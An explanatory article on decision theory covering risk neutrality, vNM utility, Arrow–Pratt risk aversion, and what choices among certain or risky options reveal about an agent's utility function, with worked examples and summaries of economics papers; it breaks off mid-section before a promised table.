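# Risk neutrality in optimising agents and why it is defined only where outcomes are uncertain

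## What does it mean for an agent to be risk-neutral toward a quantity?

An agent is risk-neutral toward a quantity when it ranks options with uncertain outcomes by the expected amount of that quantity (the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability) and ignores how spread out those amounts are. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program, and the quantity is often money but could be hectares of land or years of life. Economists use the concept to describe investors and buyers of insurance. In expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk, every agent that meets certain conditions is risk-neutral toward its own utility.

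A gamble, or lottery, is an option with an uncertain outcome, and it can be described by listing the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A sure thing is a trivial gamble, with a single outcome of probability one. Following the economist Frank Knight, many theorists reserve the word "risk" for cases where the agent knows the probabilities, or finds it suitable to act as if it knew them. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives roulette as the typical case, since a bet on number 5 at a European table wins with probability 1/37. A bet on a football match is harder to describe this way, because nobody knows the chance that the star striker gets injured. In all the gambles below, the agent has probabilities to act on, and "uncertain" has its everyday sense that more than one outcome is possible.

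### Forty dollars or a coin toss

Suppose an agent can either have $40 for certain or toss a fair coin and receive $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of the gamble is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = $50, which is what each toss would pay on average over a very long series. An agent that is risk-neutral toward dollars takes the gamble because its expected value is more than $40.

Other agents choose differently, and they are usually described with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. For the risk-neutral agent, or linear agent, utility can equal the number of dollars it receives. A square-root agent's utility is the square root of that number. It gets a utility of about 6.32 from the sure $40 and an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 from the gamble, so it takes the $40.

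The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. For the square-root agent, the coin toss has an expected utility of 5, so its certainty equivalent is $25, and the agent would trade the toss for any sure payment above that. For the linear agent, the certainty equivalent is $50. An agent is risk-averse toward dollars when its certainty equivalents are below the expected dollars, risk-seeking when they are above, and risk-neutral when the two are equal for every gamble.

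An agent whose utility is the square of the dollars is risk-seeking. The coin toss gives it an expected utility of 5,000, and its certainty equivalent is the square root of that, about $70.71, so it would turn down a sure $70 for an even chance of $100. The table compares the certainty equivalents of all these agents for options with the same expected value and different spreads.

| Option | Expected dollars | Linear agent | Square-root agent | Squaring agent |
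|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for certain | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Even chance of $40 or $60 | $50 | $50 | $49.49 | $50.99 |
| Even chance of $0 or $100 | $50 | $50 | $25 | $70.71 |

The linear agent's column never changes, which is all that "ignores the spread" means.

Taking the coin toss over $40 does not show that an agent is risk-neutral toward dollars. The linear agent takes the toss, but so do the squaring agent and a mildly risk-averse agent whose utility is dollars to the power 0.9, for which the toss has a certainty equivalent of about $46. Choosing the $40 is more informative, because it rules out risk neutrality toward dollars.

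The attitude can also differ from one range of amounts to another. Stefánsson considers an even chance of winning or losing £5,000, a gamble with an expected payoff of zero. A person who is risk-neutral toward money within £5,000 of her present wealth does not care whether she accepts. A risk-averse person would decline even if the prize were slightly larger, and a risk-seeking person would accept even if it were slightly smaller. The same person may play at the casino and insure her house. In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage tried to account for this with a utility function that makes a person risk-seeking over small sums and risk-averse over large ones.

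### Why the quantity needs a name

The square-root agent is risk-averse toward dollars. Suppose we measure its payoffs in "root-dollars", so that $100 becomes 10 and $40 becomes 6.32. The agent ranks every gamble by its expected number of root-dollars, so it is risk-neutral toward root-dollars, although neither the agent nor the coin toss has changed. The linear agent, which is risk-neutral toward dollars, is risk-seeking toward root-dollars, because it values the coin toss as highly as a sure $50, or 7.07 root-dollars, even though the toss has an expected value of only 5 root-dollars.

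The same thing happens with ordinary measures, not just artificial ones like root-dollars. An agent might be offered a choice between a square plot of land with 60-metre sides and a gamble with equal chances of a square plot with 100-metre sides and no plot. If the agent is risk-neutral toward side length, it compares 60 metres with an expected 50 and takes the certain plot. If it is risk-neutral toward area, it compares 3,600 square metres with an expected 5,000 and takes the gamble. The plots are the same in both cases, so we can't predict the agent's choice from the label "risk-neutral" unless we know which measure it applies to.

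An agent that is risk-neutral toward dollars is also risk-neutral toward cents, and toward its total wealth, which is the payoff plus whatever it already owned. These measures are rescalings of each other, meaning that one can be converted into another by multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. Rescalings are the only changes of measure that preserve risk neutrality for all gambles.

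Let f and g be two quantities, and suppose an agent is risk-neutral toward both, on all gambles over some set of outcomes. If f is the same at every outcome, the agent is indifferent among them all, so g is constant too and the claim is trivial. Otherwise choose outcomes L and H with f(H) greater than f(L). The agent prefers H to L, so g(H) is greater than g(L) as well. Take any outcome x for which f(x) lies between f(L) and f(H), and let

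p = (f(x) − f(L)) / (f(H) − f(L)).

A gamble that yields H with probability p, and L otherwise, has an expected f of exactly f(x). The agent is therefore indifferent between this gamble and x. Since it also ranks gambles by expected g, the same indifference implies g(x) = p·g(H) + (1 − p)·g(L). Putting in the value of p gives

g(x) = a·f(x) + b, where a = (g(H) − g(L)) / (f(H) − f(L)) and b = g(L) − a·f(L).

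The constant a is positive, and neither constant depends on x. If f(x) is higher than f(H), the same argument works with H as the middle outcome and x as the top prize. If f(x) is lower than f(L), it works with L as the middle outcome and x as the bottom one. So g is a rescaling of f.

The proof uses gambles with every value of p. Sure amounts have the same order whether ranked by dollars or by the square root of dollars, so an agent choosing only among them could maximise both.

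### Choices and feelings

Whether an agent is risk-neutral depends on how it ranks gambles, which its choices show, not on what it feels. A person who dreads every coin toss but always picks the option with the highest expected dollar amount is risk-neutral toward dollars. Likewise, a trading program with no feelings can be risk-averse.

This fits economists' traditional distrust, which Stefánsson describes, of claims about people's attitudes that cannot be restated as claims about choice. Some economists even defined preference as a tendency to choose. A weaker and less controversial view is that a rational person who prefers one option tends to choose it when she can. Both views include hypothetical choices, because an agent faces only a few of the gambles over which the theory gives it preferences. On this reading, utility is a numerical description of preferences and need not correspond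 to anything the agent recognises in its own thinking. Stefánsson therefore speaks of "representing" an agent as a maximiser of expected utility, meaning that the agent chooses as if it had done the calculation.

### Ordinal utility and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The word "utility" covers two kinds of number, and much confusion about risk comes from treating them as one.

Ordinal utility records only the order of an agent's preferences. If an agent prefers more money to less, any function that rises with money is a correct ordinal utility for it, including dollars, the square root of dollars and dollars squared. If one outcome has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 5, the agent prefers the first, but the size of the gap has no meaning.

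Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, or vNM utility for short, carries more information. It is a function on outcomes whose expected value ranks gambles as the agent does. The linear agent and the square-root agent have the same ordinal utility and different vNM utilities, which is why they part company over the coin toss. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when such a function exists. Their theorem starts from an agent's preferences among gambles and places conditions, or axioms, on them. Stefánsson presents the axioms in a version chosen for teaching, which comes to the following in plain words:

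- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- **Continuity.** If one gamble is worse than another and a third is better, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
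- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- **Reduction of compound lotteries.** Only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter, however many stages lead to them.

Continuity seems harder to accept when the worst outcome is death. Many people say they would never risk death for a chance to win £10. But Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing a street carries a small chance of death.

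The coin toss illustrates independence. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100. Now suppose the agent gets its chosen option only if a second coin lands heads, and otherwise gets nothing. The choice is now between an even chance of $40 and a one-in-four chance of $100. Under independence, the agent must still prefer the option with the $40, because the added chance of nothing is the same for both. Reduction allows the two coin tosses to count as a single one-in-four chance. In Stefánsson's example of reduction, a prize for three heads in a row is worth the same as that prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight.

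If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected u is higher. An agent with such a function is an expected-utility maximiser. Conversely, any agent that ranks gambles by the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms. The function u is unique up to rescaling, by the proof above with u in place of f. The proof of the theorem builds u from the agent's choices among gambles, much as a thermometer scale is built from two fixed points and the intervals between them.

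An expected-utility maximiser is therefore risk-neutral toward its own vNM utility. It is indifferent between a sure outcome of utility 5 and any gamble with an expected utility of 5. Stefánsson adds that the theory does not assume risk neutrality toward outcomes, such as levels of wealth. He considers this fortunate because he finds universal risk neutrality implausible both as a description of people and as a rule for them. The square-root agent and the linear agent both maximise expected utility. Agents that break the axioms may have no vNM function, and the question is less simple for them.

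### Curvature

An expected-utility maximiser's attitude to monetary risk depends on the shape of its vNM utility plotted against money. If the plot is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If it is concave, flattening as money increases, the agent is risk-averse, because a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away. If it is convex, steepening as money increases, the agent is risk-seeking.

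The textbook chapter *Risk* compares £100 for certain with a 20% chance of £1,000, a gamble worth £200 in expectation. If the agent's utilities for £0, £100 and £1,000 are 0, 1 and 4, the gamble's expected utility is 0.8, which is less than the utility of £100, so the agent takes the £100. If the utility of £0 is zero, the agent makes this choice whenever £1,000 has less than five times the utility of £100.

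To compare agents, economists need a measure of how strongly the curve bends. The second derivative u″, the rate at which the slope changes, will not do by itself, because doubling every utility doubles u″ and leaves the agent's choices as they were. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the problem. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, or Arrow–Pratt coefficient after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, is

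−u″ / u′.

The Arrow–Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), stays the same when u is rescaled. It is zero when u is a straight line, positive when u is concave and negative when u is convex. For an agent with u(x) = √x, it is 1/(2x) at x dollars, so it shrinks as the amount grows.

The coefficient has a direct meaning in dollars. Let a gamble have mean m and variance σ², and let π be the amount by which its certainty equivalent falls short of m. Then u(m − π) equals the gamble's expected utility. When the spread is small, the left side is close to u(m) − π·u′(m) and the right side is close to u(m) + ½σ²·u″(m). Setting these equal gives

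π ≈ ½σ² × (−u″(m) / u′(m)).

The formula is suited to small gambles. For the even chance of $40 or $60, the variance is 100 and the square-root agent's coefficient at $50 is 0.01, so the formula gives a shortfall of 50 cents, close to the true figure of 51 cents in the table. For the even chance of $0 or $100, the formula gives $12.50, but the true shortfall is $25.

The coefficient also explains why the same stakes can lead to different choices. Suppose the square-root function applies to total wealth and the agent already has $10,000. The curve is almost straight there, so the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is $49.94, and the agent now chooses the gamble over the $40. Whether real people behave this way is disputed. The statistician Gelman (2014) argues that curved utility functions for money cannot explain everyday risk aversion.

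Curvature, like risk neutrality, depends on the quantity on the horizontal axis. If we plot the square-root agent's utility against the square root of dollars, it is a straight line, with an Arrow–Pratt coefficient of zero. In *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, Aumann (2016) looks for a definition of risk aversion that uses only the agent's preference order, without numbers. He finds that his definitions agree with the Arrow–Pratt definition when it is applied on the appropriate scale, which in general is not money.

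The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* treats a reduced appetite for variance in payouts as the definition of concavity. It first describes a concave agent without mentioning gambles, as one that values each further unit less, but calls this description rough and questions whether it means anything apart from expected values. This doubt is reasonable, because if we know only how an agent ranks sure outcomes, we can stretch or squeeze the utility numbers until the curve has any rising shape we like.

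### A dispute about the definition

In the 2010 LessWrong post "The Irrationality Game", Will_Newsome asked readers to state a belief that they held but expected other readers to reject, and to give the probability that it was true. One commenter gave 70% to the claim that no representation of a human being's values makes risk neutrality unambiguously rational.

Someone replied by asking what the risk neutrality was toward. If the point was that people are not risk-neutral about money, their preferences alone would show it, with no need to discuss representations. If the point concerned units of utility, an agent that satisfies the vNM axioms is already risk-neutral toward those units. The claim was then narrowed to say that a utility function does not describe human values well if the term means "a function which an optimizing agent will behave risk-neutrally towards".

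Another participant found this definition incomprehensible and asked what it could mean to behave risk-neutrally toward a function, arguing that such behaviour requires an environment with some potential risks. This participant preferred to define a utility function as the one that, when maximised, explains an agent's goal-directed actions. The other party replied that everything that optimises needs an environment to do it in, and that any utility function extracted from a person's values would make sense only relative to an environment with risks. One of the two then ended the exchange, having decided that trying further to understand each other would not be worth the time.

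The answer and the objector were both partly right. The definition in terms of risk neutrality is a fair description of vNM utility, and the theorem makes it exact. The objector was right that the definition concerns how the agent ranks gambles, so the agent can't show risk neutrality in an environment without them. But the property can still exist there, because an agent can have a settled disposition toward gambles it never meets. The answer was too strong, because an ordinal utility function can be extracted from choices among certain outcomes and makes sense without any risk.

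The objector's own definition has the same gap. Where outcomes are uncertain, an agent cannot maximise the utility it will receive, because it does not know what that will be. If it maximises expected utility instead, it behaves risk-neutrally toward the utility function, and the two definitions coincide. Where every outcome is certain, the linear agent, the square-root agent and the squaring agent act alike, and any of their three utility functions explains everything they do.

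## What can choices reveal when every outcome is certain?

When every option has one certain outcome, an agent's choices reveal how it ranks those outcomes. Without further assumptions about the agent, we can't infer anything else from them, including its attitude to risk.

### Why any increasing transformation gives the same choices

Suppose an agent chooses from a menu in which each option leads to one known outcome, and it picks the outcome x with the highest utility u(x). Let φ be any strictly increasing function. If u(x) is greater than u(y), then φ(u(x)) is greater than φ(u(y)), and if u(x) and u(y) are equal, so are φ(u(x)) and φ(u(y)). The outcome with the highest u therefore also has the highest φ(u). This is true for every menu, so an agent that maximises φ(u) makes the same choices as one that maximises u.

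The converse also holds. If u and v lead to the same choice from every pair of outcomes, including the same ties, then outcomes with equal u have equal v, and outcomes with higher u have higher v. So v is an increasing transformation of u. Choices among sure outcomes therefore determine the utility function only up to an increasing transformation.

The number of actions an agent takes before it reaches an outcome makes no difference. Without chance, a plan of a hundred moves leads to one known result, so choosing the plan amounts to choosing the result.

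The proof fails for gambles because the agent averages each gamble's utilities before comparing gambles, and the average of φ(u) is generally not φ applied to the average of u. The two are always equal when φ is a rescaling, so rescaling a vNM utility function leaves the choices among gambles unchanged.

### Three functions and two gambles

The table applies three utility functions to some sure amounts and to the coin toss from the previous section.

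| Option | Utility x | Utility √x | Utility x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | 40 | 6.32 | 1,600 |
| $60 | 60 | 7.75 | 3,600 |
| $100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Even chance of $0 or $100 | 50 | 5 | 5,000 |

In every column, utility rises with the sure amount, so all three agents take the largest on any menu.

Two choices involving the coin toss are enough to tell the three agents apart. Only the square-root agent prefers a sure $40 to the toss. When the sure amount is $60, the linear agent also prefers it, and only the squaring agent still takes the toss.

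If we rescale each function so that $0 has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 1, the utility of $40 is 0.4 for the linear agent, 0.63 for the square-root agent and 0.16 for the squaring agent. From choices among the sure amounts, we can infer only that this utility lies between 0 and 1. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for all three agents, so an agent's choice between the toss and $40 also shows whether its utility for $40 is above or below 0.5.

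### Spending savings without risk

A complete record of someone's spending might seem more informative than a single choice among three amounts of money. In *Utility theory front to back*, Cox, Hobson and Obłój (2012) study an investor who lives off her savings. They suppose that an observer knows how fast she would spend at every date and every level of wealth, and ask which utility functions would make this spending optimal.

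In the version without risk, savings earn no interest. The investor starts with wealth x, and her utility from spending at rate c at time t is u(t, c). She chooses a spending plan that maximises her total utility over all future time without spending more than x altogether.

Under the best plan, one more dollar adds the same utility at every date, because otherwise she would gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. The marginal utility u′(t, c), the slope of u as spending rises, therefore has a single value λ throughout the plan. If she starts richer, she chooses a different plan with a lower λ. The observer can see which amounts at which dates belong to the same plan and so have equal marginal utility, but cannot tell from her spending how much lower λ is on a rich plan than on a poor one.

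Cox and colleagues represent this missing information by a function D, where D(x) is the rate at which λ falls as starting wealth rises. Their theorem requires a reasonably smooth spending rule under which a richer investor spends more at every date and all the money is eventually spent. Let y(t, c) be the starting wealth from which the investor would be spending c at time t. Now choose any positive function D whose integral from x to infinity is finite for every positive x, and set

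u′(t, c) = the integral of D from y(t, c) to infinity.

With this utility function, the observed plan is the unique best plan from every starting wealth. Because D is positive, u is concave in spending, so replacing the planned amount c with another amount C changes utility at that date by at most u′(t, c) × (C − c), which equals λ × (C − c). Summed over all dates, the change is at most λ × (the new plan's total spending − x). The new plan's total spending cannot exceed x, so the change is never positive. This argument works for any permitted D, so infinitely many utility functions fit the same behaviour.

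### An investor who spends a fixed fraction of her wealth

Suppose the investor always spends at the rate c = κw, where w is her current wealth and κ is a positive constant. Her wealth then shrinks from x at time 0 to x·exp(−κt) at time t, when her spending rate is κx·exp(−κt). If κ is 0.1 per year and she starts with $100, she spends at a rate of $10 a year at first and about $3.68 a year after ten years.

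The next step is to work backwards from spending to starting wealth. An investor who is spending c at time t must have started with

y = (c/κ)·exp(κt).

A rate of $3.68 a year after ten years gives back the $100. The remaining steps are to choose D, integrate it from y to infinity to get the marginal utility, and calculate the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″/u′. The table shows the results for three choices of D from Cox and colleagues, where γ, ζ and η are positive constants.

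| D(x) | Marginal utility | Coefficient of absolute risk aversion | As spending rises, risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ·x^(−γ−1) | y^(−γ) | γ/c | falls |
| exp(−ζx) | exp(−ζy)/ζ | ζ·exp(κt)/κ | stays the same |
| x·exp(−ηx²) | exp(−ηy²)/(2η) | 2ηc·exp(2κt)/κ² | rises |

Each marginal utility depends on the date and the amount only through y, and y is constant along a plan. Spending κw is therefore optimal under all three utility functions. But if we used them to predict how the investor would respond to gambles, we would get three different answers about whether she becomes more willing to take risks as she spends more.

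There is a further ambiguity, because adding B·c to the utility at every date, for any positive constant B, does not change the best plan. Every plan that uses up the starting wealth gains the same amount, B·x. But u′ rises by B and u″ does not change, so the coefficient falls. A large enough B makes it as small as we like at any given level of spending.

An investor's spending can sometimes rule out an attitude to risk. In another of the paper's examples, her wealth after t years is below 1/t however rich she was at the start. No choice of D then makes her risk aversion fall as her spending rises, although some choices make it increase. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that total utility is the sum of the utilities at each date.

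### Adding a risky asset

Cox and colleagues then let the investor buy a risky asset. Its price follows the Black–Scholes model, a standard finance model in which returns have constant volatility σ. The asset's Sharpe ratio θ, which is its expected return above the interest rate r divided by σ, is also constant. The investor spends at the rate c(t, w), holds π(t, w) dollars of the asset, and maximises the expected total of u.

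Let v(t, w) be the highest expected utility she can get from time t onwards with wealth w, and let v′ and v″ be its first and second derivatives in wealth. Her best holding is

π = (θ/σ) × (−v′/v″).

She holds more of the asset when its reward for risk is high, and less when v is strongly curved. An observer who knows θ and σ can rearrange the formula to get her coefficient of absolute risk aversion toward wealth, −v″/v′ = θ/(σπ). At the best plan, an extra dollar adds the same utility whether she spends it or keeps it, so her coefficient for spending is θ/(σπ) divided by the rate at which her spending rises with wealth. The amount she invests thus determines the part of the utility function that D left open.

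The investor's behaviour also has to pass a test. Writing derivatives as subscripts, holdings and spending must satisfy

π_t = −½σ²π²π_ww + (c − rw)π_w − πc_w + rπ.

This is Black's equation, which the economist Fischer Black first derived in 1968. It requires an investor's present holdings, later holdings and spending to be consistent with one another, because how she feels about losing wealth today depends on what she would have done with it later. Cox and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and a requirement that she plans to use up her wealth, her behaviour maximises the expected total of some utility function if and only if it satisfies the equation.

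Suppose an investor holds φw^α dollars of the asset, where φ is a positive constant, and neither this rule nor her spending rule changes over time. Black's equation then implies negative spending at some levels of wealth unless α = 1. An investor who follows such a rule with α = 2 isn't maximising expected utility in this model, whatever her tastes.

*Rationalizing Investors Choice* (2013) reports that Black called a utility function "a foreign concept for most individuals" and suggested that people state how they would consume instead of how they rank gambles. Given an investor's spending rule and her initial holdings at each level of wealth, Black's equation yields her later holdings without anyone writing down a utility function.

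Now return to the investor who spends κw, and suppose that she keeps a constant fraction φ of her wealth in the asset. Both π_t and π_ww are zero, and the remaining terms of Black's equation are (κ − r)wφ − φwκ + rφw, which cancel. Her coefficient for spending is θ/(σφwκ), or γ/c with

γ = θ/(σφ).

This is the first row of the table above, and the share of wealth an investor holds in the asset now determines γ. If θ is 0.3 and σ is 0.2, an investor with half her wealth in the asset has a γ of 3, and one with three quarters in it has a γ of 2, even if both spend 10% of their wealth a year. More generally, if an investor spends κw, her risk aversion falls as her spending rises if and only if she puts more dollars into the asset as she gets richer.

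These calculations use the investor's own beliefs about the asset. If she thinks the Sharpe ratio is 0.2, holding half her wealth in the asset implies a γ of 2 instead of 3. Cox and colleagues argue that an observer who does not know her beliefs will generally find a family of utility functions that fit, each with a different Sharpe ratio. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) starts from their results and adds the investor's time preference to what the observer must infer.

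### Measuring more than an order without any risk

Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and his followers found they could explain consumer demand with ordinal utility alone. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call the resulting doctrine ordinalism and divide it into three claims: utility functions only represent preferences, preferences only order the options, and choices only give us information about that order. In 1935 the economist R. G. D. Allen wrote that acts of choice could not express comparisons between increments of preference, which needed introspection or questioning.

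Ordinalism is right about single amounts of money, but the matter is less simple when options have several parts. Suppose an agent gets a sure amount a to spend this year and a sure amount b to spend next year, and ranks the pairs (a, b) by √a + √b. We do not know this formula, but we can find out which pairs the agent considers equally good:

- $0 this year and $3,600 next year is as good as $100 and $2,500.
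- $100 and $3,600 is as good as $400 and $2,500.
- $400 and $3,600 is as good as $900 and $2,500.

In each case, the agent's money next year drops from $3,600 to $2,500. An increase in this year's money from $0 to $100, from $100 to $400 or from $400 to $900 exactly makes up for this loss. If the agent's utility is a sum of a part for this year and a part for next year, these three increases must add equal utility. We can use these equal steps to mark out a utility scale for this year's money, and the scale is √a. An agent that ranks pairs by a + b would need $1,100 more this year to make up for each drop, so choices between sure pairs distinguish it from the square-root agent.

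The method depends on preferences being additive, meaning that a sum of separate utilities for the parts of each option represents them. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 when this is possible, and *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) extends his theorem. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and the amounts of each good must vary without gaps. If at least three goods matter to the agent, the remaining condition is that when two options contain the same amount of a good, that amount does not affect which option the agent prefers. For example, suppose an agent will get nothing in the third year and prefers $60 this year and $40 next year to $40 this year and $60 next year. It must have the same preference if it will get $100 in the third year. Someone whose spending forms habits may well violate this condition.

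With only two goods, Debreu's theorem needs a different condition, the Thomsen condition. If (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). If utility is a sum, this follows from adding the two equalities and cancelling the utilities of b and t, which appear on both sides.

Wakker notes that the additive scale is unique up to rescaling, just like vNM utility. This uniqueness holds only if we require a sum of separate utilities for the two years. The square of √a + √b, which is a + b + 2√(ab), ranks all the sure pairs in the same order but is not such a sum. Baccelli and Mongin point out that vNM utility has the same limitation. If an agent's utilities are positive, it makes the same choices among gambles when it squares its expected utility, so vNM utility is unique up to rescaling only among functions whose expected value represents the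 preferences. They call such a utility function "relatively cardinal". Writing alone, Baccelli lists choice under risk, choice over time and other additively separable structures as the usual ways of giving utility differences a definite meaning.

Cox and colleagues found infinitely many utility functions for a riskless investor whose utility was a sum over dates because the observer saw how she traded off dates at only one price. She could always exchange a dollar at one date for a dollar at any other. A change in the interest rate would reveal more, without any gamble. For example, in the first row of the earlier table, with κ = 0.1 and a starting wealth of $100, investors with γ = 1 and γ = 2 both start by spending at a rate of $10 a year when interest is zero. If savings earn 4% a year and their utility functions stay the same, the investor with γ = 1 still starts at $10, but the one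 with γ = 2 starts at $12.

A stronger assumption about utility can determine γ without a second interest rate. Suppose the investor has the same utility function U at every date and discounts it at a known rate δ, so that u(t, c) = exp(−δt)·U(c). Marginal utility can then be constant along a plan with spending κw only if U′(c) is proportional to c^(−δ/κ). This rules out the other two rows of the table, and γ must be δ/κ, which is 2 if κ is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. Paul Samuelson used a similar assumption in a 1937 paper that economists know mainly as the origin of discounted utility. Fiévet (2022) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that the paper was primarily about measuring utility and dealt with decisions over time only indirectly.

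### Why the scale does not settle the gambles

Ranking gambles by the expected value of a scale measured in this way requires a further assumption, because agents with identical preferences among sure pairs can differ about gambles. Suppose an agent has $2,500 to spend this year, and next year's amount depends on a coin toss that pays $10,000 or nothing. Each agent in the table ranks sure pairs by √a + √b.

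| How the agent ranks gambles | Certainty equivalent of the toss |
|---|---|
| By the expected value of √a + √b | $2,500 |
| By the expected value of (√a + √b)² | about $3,820 |
| By replacing next year's gamble with its expected dollars, then applying √a + √b | $5,000 |

Only the agent in the top row would accept a sure $3,000 next year instead of the toss. We could not have predicted this from the agents' choices among sure pairs, because every agent makes the same choices there.

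*On the Recoverability of Risk and Time Preferences* (Polemarchakis and Selden, 1984) treats the two kinds of preference as separate from the start. The consumer has an ordinal utility function U for sure pairs of present and future consumption and, for each level of present consumption, a vNM function V for gambles over future consumption. Like the agent in the bottom row, the consumer uses V to replace each gamble with its certainty equivalent and then uses U to compare the resulting sure pairs.

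A single vNM function covers both kinds of choice only if the preferences meet a condition that Polemarchakis and Selden call coherence. It requires that replacing the outcomes of a coin toss with equally good ones leaves the toss equally good. The agent in the bottom row violates this condition. It considers ($0, $3,600) as good as ($100, $2,500), and ($0, $10,000) as good as ($100, $8,100). For a toss between the two pairs that start with $0, the average of next year's amounts is $6,800, so the agent's value is √6,800, or 82.46. For a toss between the two pairs that start with $100, the average is $5,300 and the value is 10 + √5,300, or 82.80. The agent therefore prefers the second toss, even though it considers the two tosses' outcomes equally good whichever way the coin lands.

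For one standard family of functions, an agent is coherent exactly when its relative risk aversion equals one divided by its elasticity of substitution. Relative risk aversion is the Arrow–Pratt coefficient multiplied by the amount consumed, and the elasticity of substitution measures how readily the consumer shifts spending between periods when their relative price changes. The ranking by √a + √b has an elasticity of 2, so coherence requires a relative risk aversion of ½. The agent in the bottom row has a relative risk aversion of zero, so it is not coherent. The other two rows show that even coherent agents can differ. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give the conditions under which a scale of preference differences and a vNM function are rescalings of each other.

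An observer can recover both functions from market behaviour if the consumer can save in both a safe asset and a risky one. Polemarchakis and Selden show that demand for present consumption and both assets, observed at different prices, determines U up to an increasing transformation and V up to rescaling. The observer needs to know only the mean and variance of the risky asset's return. But if the consumer can save only in a single risky asset, different pairs of U and V can in general produce the same savings, even though the return on those savings is uncertain.

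## Which gambles must an environment offer before a risk attitude is fixed?

We know an expected-utility maximiser's attitude to risk once we know how it ranks every sure outcome against gambles between the best outcome and the worst. Most environments offer only some of these choices, so a risk-averse agent can look risk-neutral in the choices it faces.

### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction begins by assigning utilities of 0 and 1 to the worst and best outcomes, here $0 and $100. These two numbers are arbitrary because utilities can be rescaled. To find the utility of $40, we offer the agent either a sure $40 or a "standard gamble" that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers the gamble when p is 1 and the $40 when p is 0. By continuity, it is indifferent at some p in between. There is only one such p, because independence implies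 that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the better prize. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the utility of $40 is p.

These utilities determine how the agent ranks all other gambles. For the square-root agent, the utility of $40 is 0.632 and the utility of $60 is 0.775. Suppose the agent has an even chance of $40 or $60, and we replace each prize with the standard gamble that the agent likes equally well. By independence, the agent is indifferent to the change. The new two-stage gamble ends in either $100 or nothing, and by reduction only the overall chance of $100 matters, which is ½ × 0.632 + ½ × 0.775, or about 0.704. We can convert any gamble into a chance of $100 in this way, and that chance always equals the gamble's expected utility.

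### How many choices it takes

We have to infer the value of p at which an agent is indifferent from its choices, and each choice shows only whether the utility of $40 is above or below p. The quickest way to narrow the range is to set p at its midpoint each time, as in the table for the square-root agent.

| Question | Chance of $100 in the gamble | Agent's choice | Remaining range for the utility of $40 |
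|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $40 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 5/8 | $40 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 11/16 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 5 | 21/32 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6563 |
| 6 | 41/64 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6406 |
| 7 | 81/128 | gamble | 0.625 to 0.6328 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven questions place the utility within an interval of width 1/128. But no number of halving questions can establish risk neutrality toward dollars, which requires a utility of exactly 0.4. The linear agent's answers would keep narrowing the range around 0.4, but that range would always include the utilities of slightly risk-averse and slightly risk-seeking agents. If we happened to set p at 0.4, the linear agent would be indifferent, but it would still have to choose, and its choice would look like a preference.

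Even an exact utility of 0.4 for $40 gives only one point on the curve, which could still bend at amounts above or below $40. But if we know that the agent is never risk-seeking, one point on the straight line between the curve's endpoints is enough to show that the agent is risk-neutral over that range. Its utility function is concave, and a concave curve that touches that line anywhere between the endpoints must follow it throughout.

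The environment does not have to offer every probability. With a fair coin and a wide choice of sure amounts, we can find the amount that the agent likes as much as a toss for $0 or $100, and give it a utility of 0.5. For the square-root agent, this is $25. A toss for $25 or $100 then gives the amount with a utility of 0.75, which is $56.25, and a toss for $0 or $25 gives the amount with a utility of 0.25, which is $6.25. By repeating this, we can fill in the utility curve as finely as we like.

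However, the gambles must connect all the outcomes. Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility per dollar up to $100 and half a unit for each dollar above that. If every gamble it meets has all its prizes below $100 or all above $100, it ranks them by expected dollars and looks risk-neutral. Its risk aversion shows only in gambles with prizes on both sides of $100. For example, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $0 or $200 is $75, not $100. If each dollar above $100 added two units of utility, the certainty equivalent would be $125, but the agent would still look risk-neutral in the gambles that do not cross $100.

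### Gambles on two goods

A similar problem arises when outcomes have more than one part. Suppose a baker has x kilos of flour and y kilos of butter, and her vNM utility is √(xy). Multiplying both amounts by k gives her a utility of √(kx × ky) = k√(xy), which is linear in k, so she is risk-neutral about the size of a delivery with a fixed ratio of flour to butter. If only the flour varies, her utility is proportional to √x, so she is risk-averse about the amount of flour. The table compares three gambles with the sure bundle that contains the same average amount of each good.

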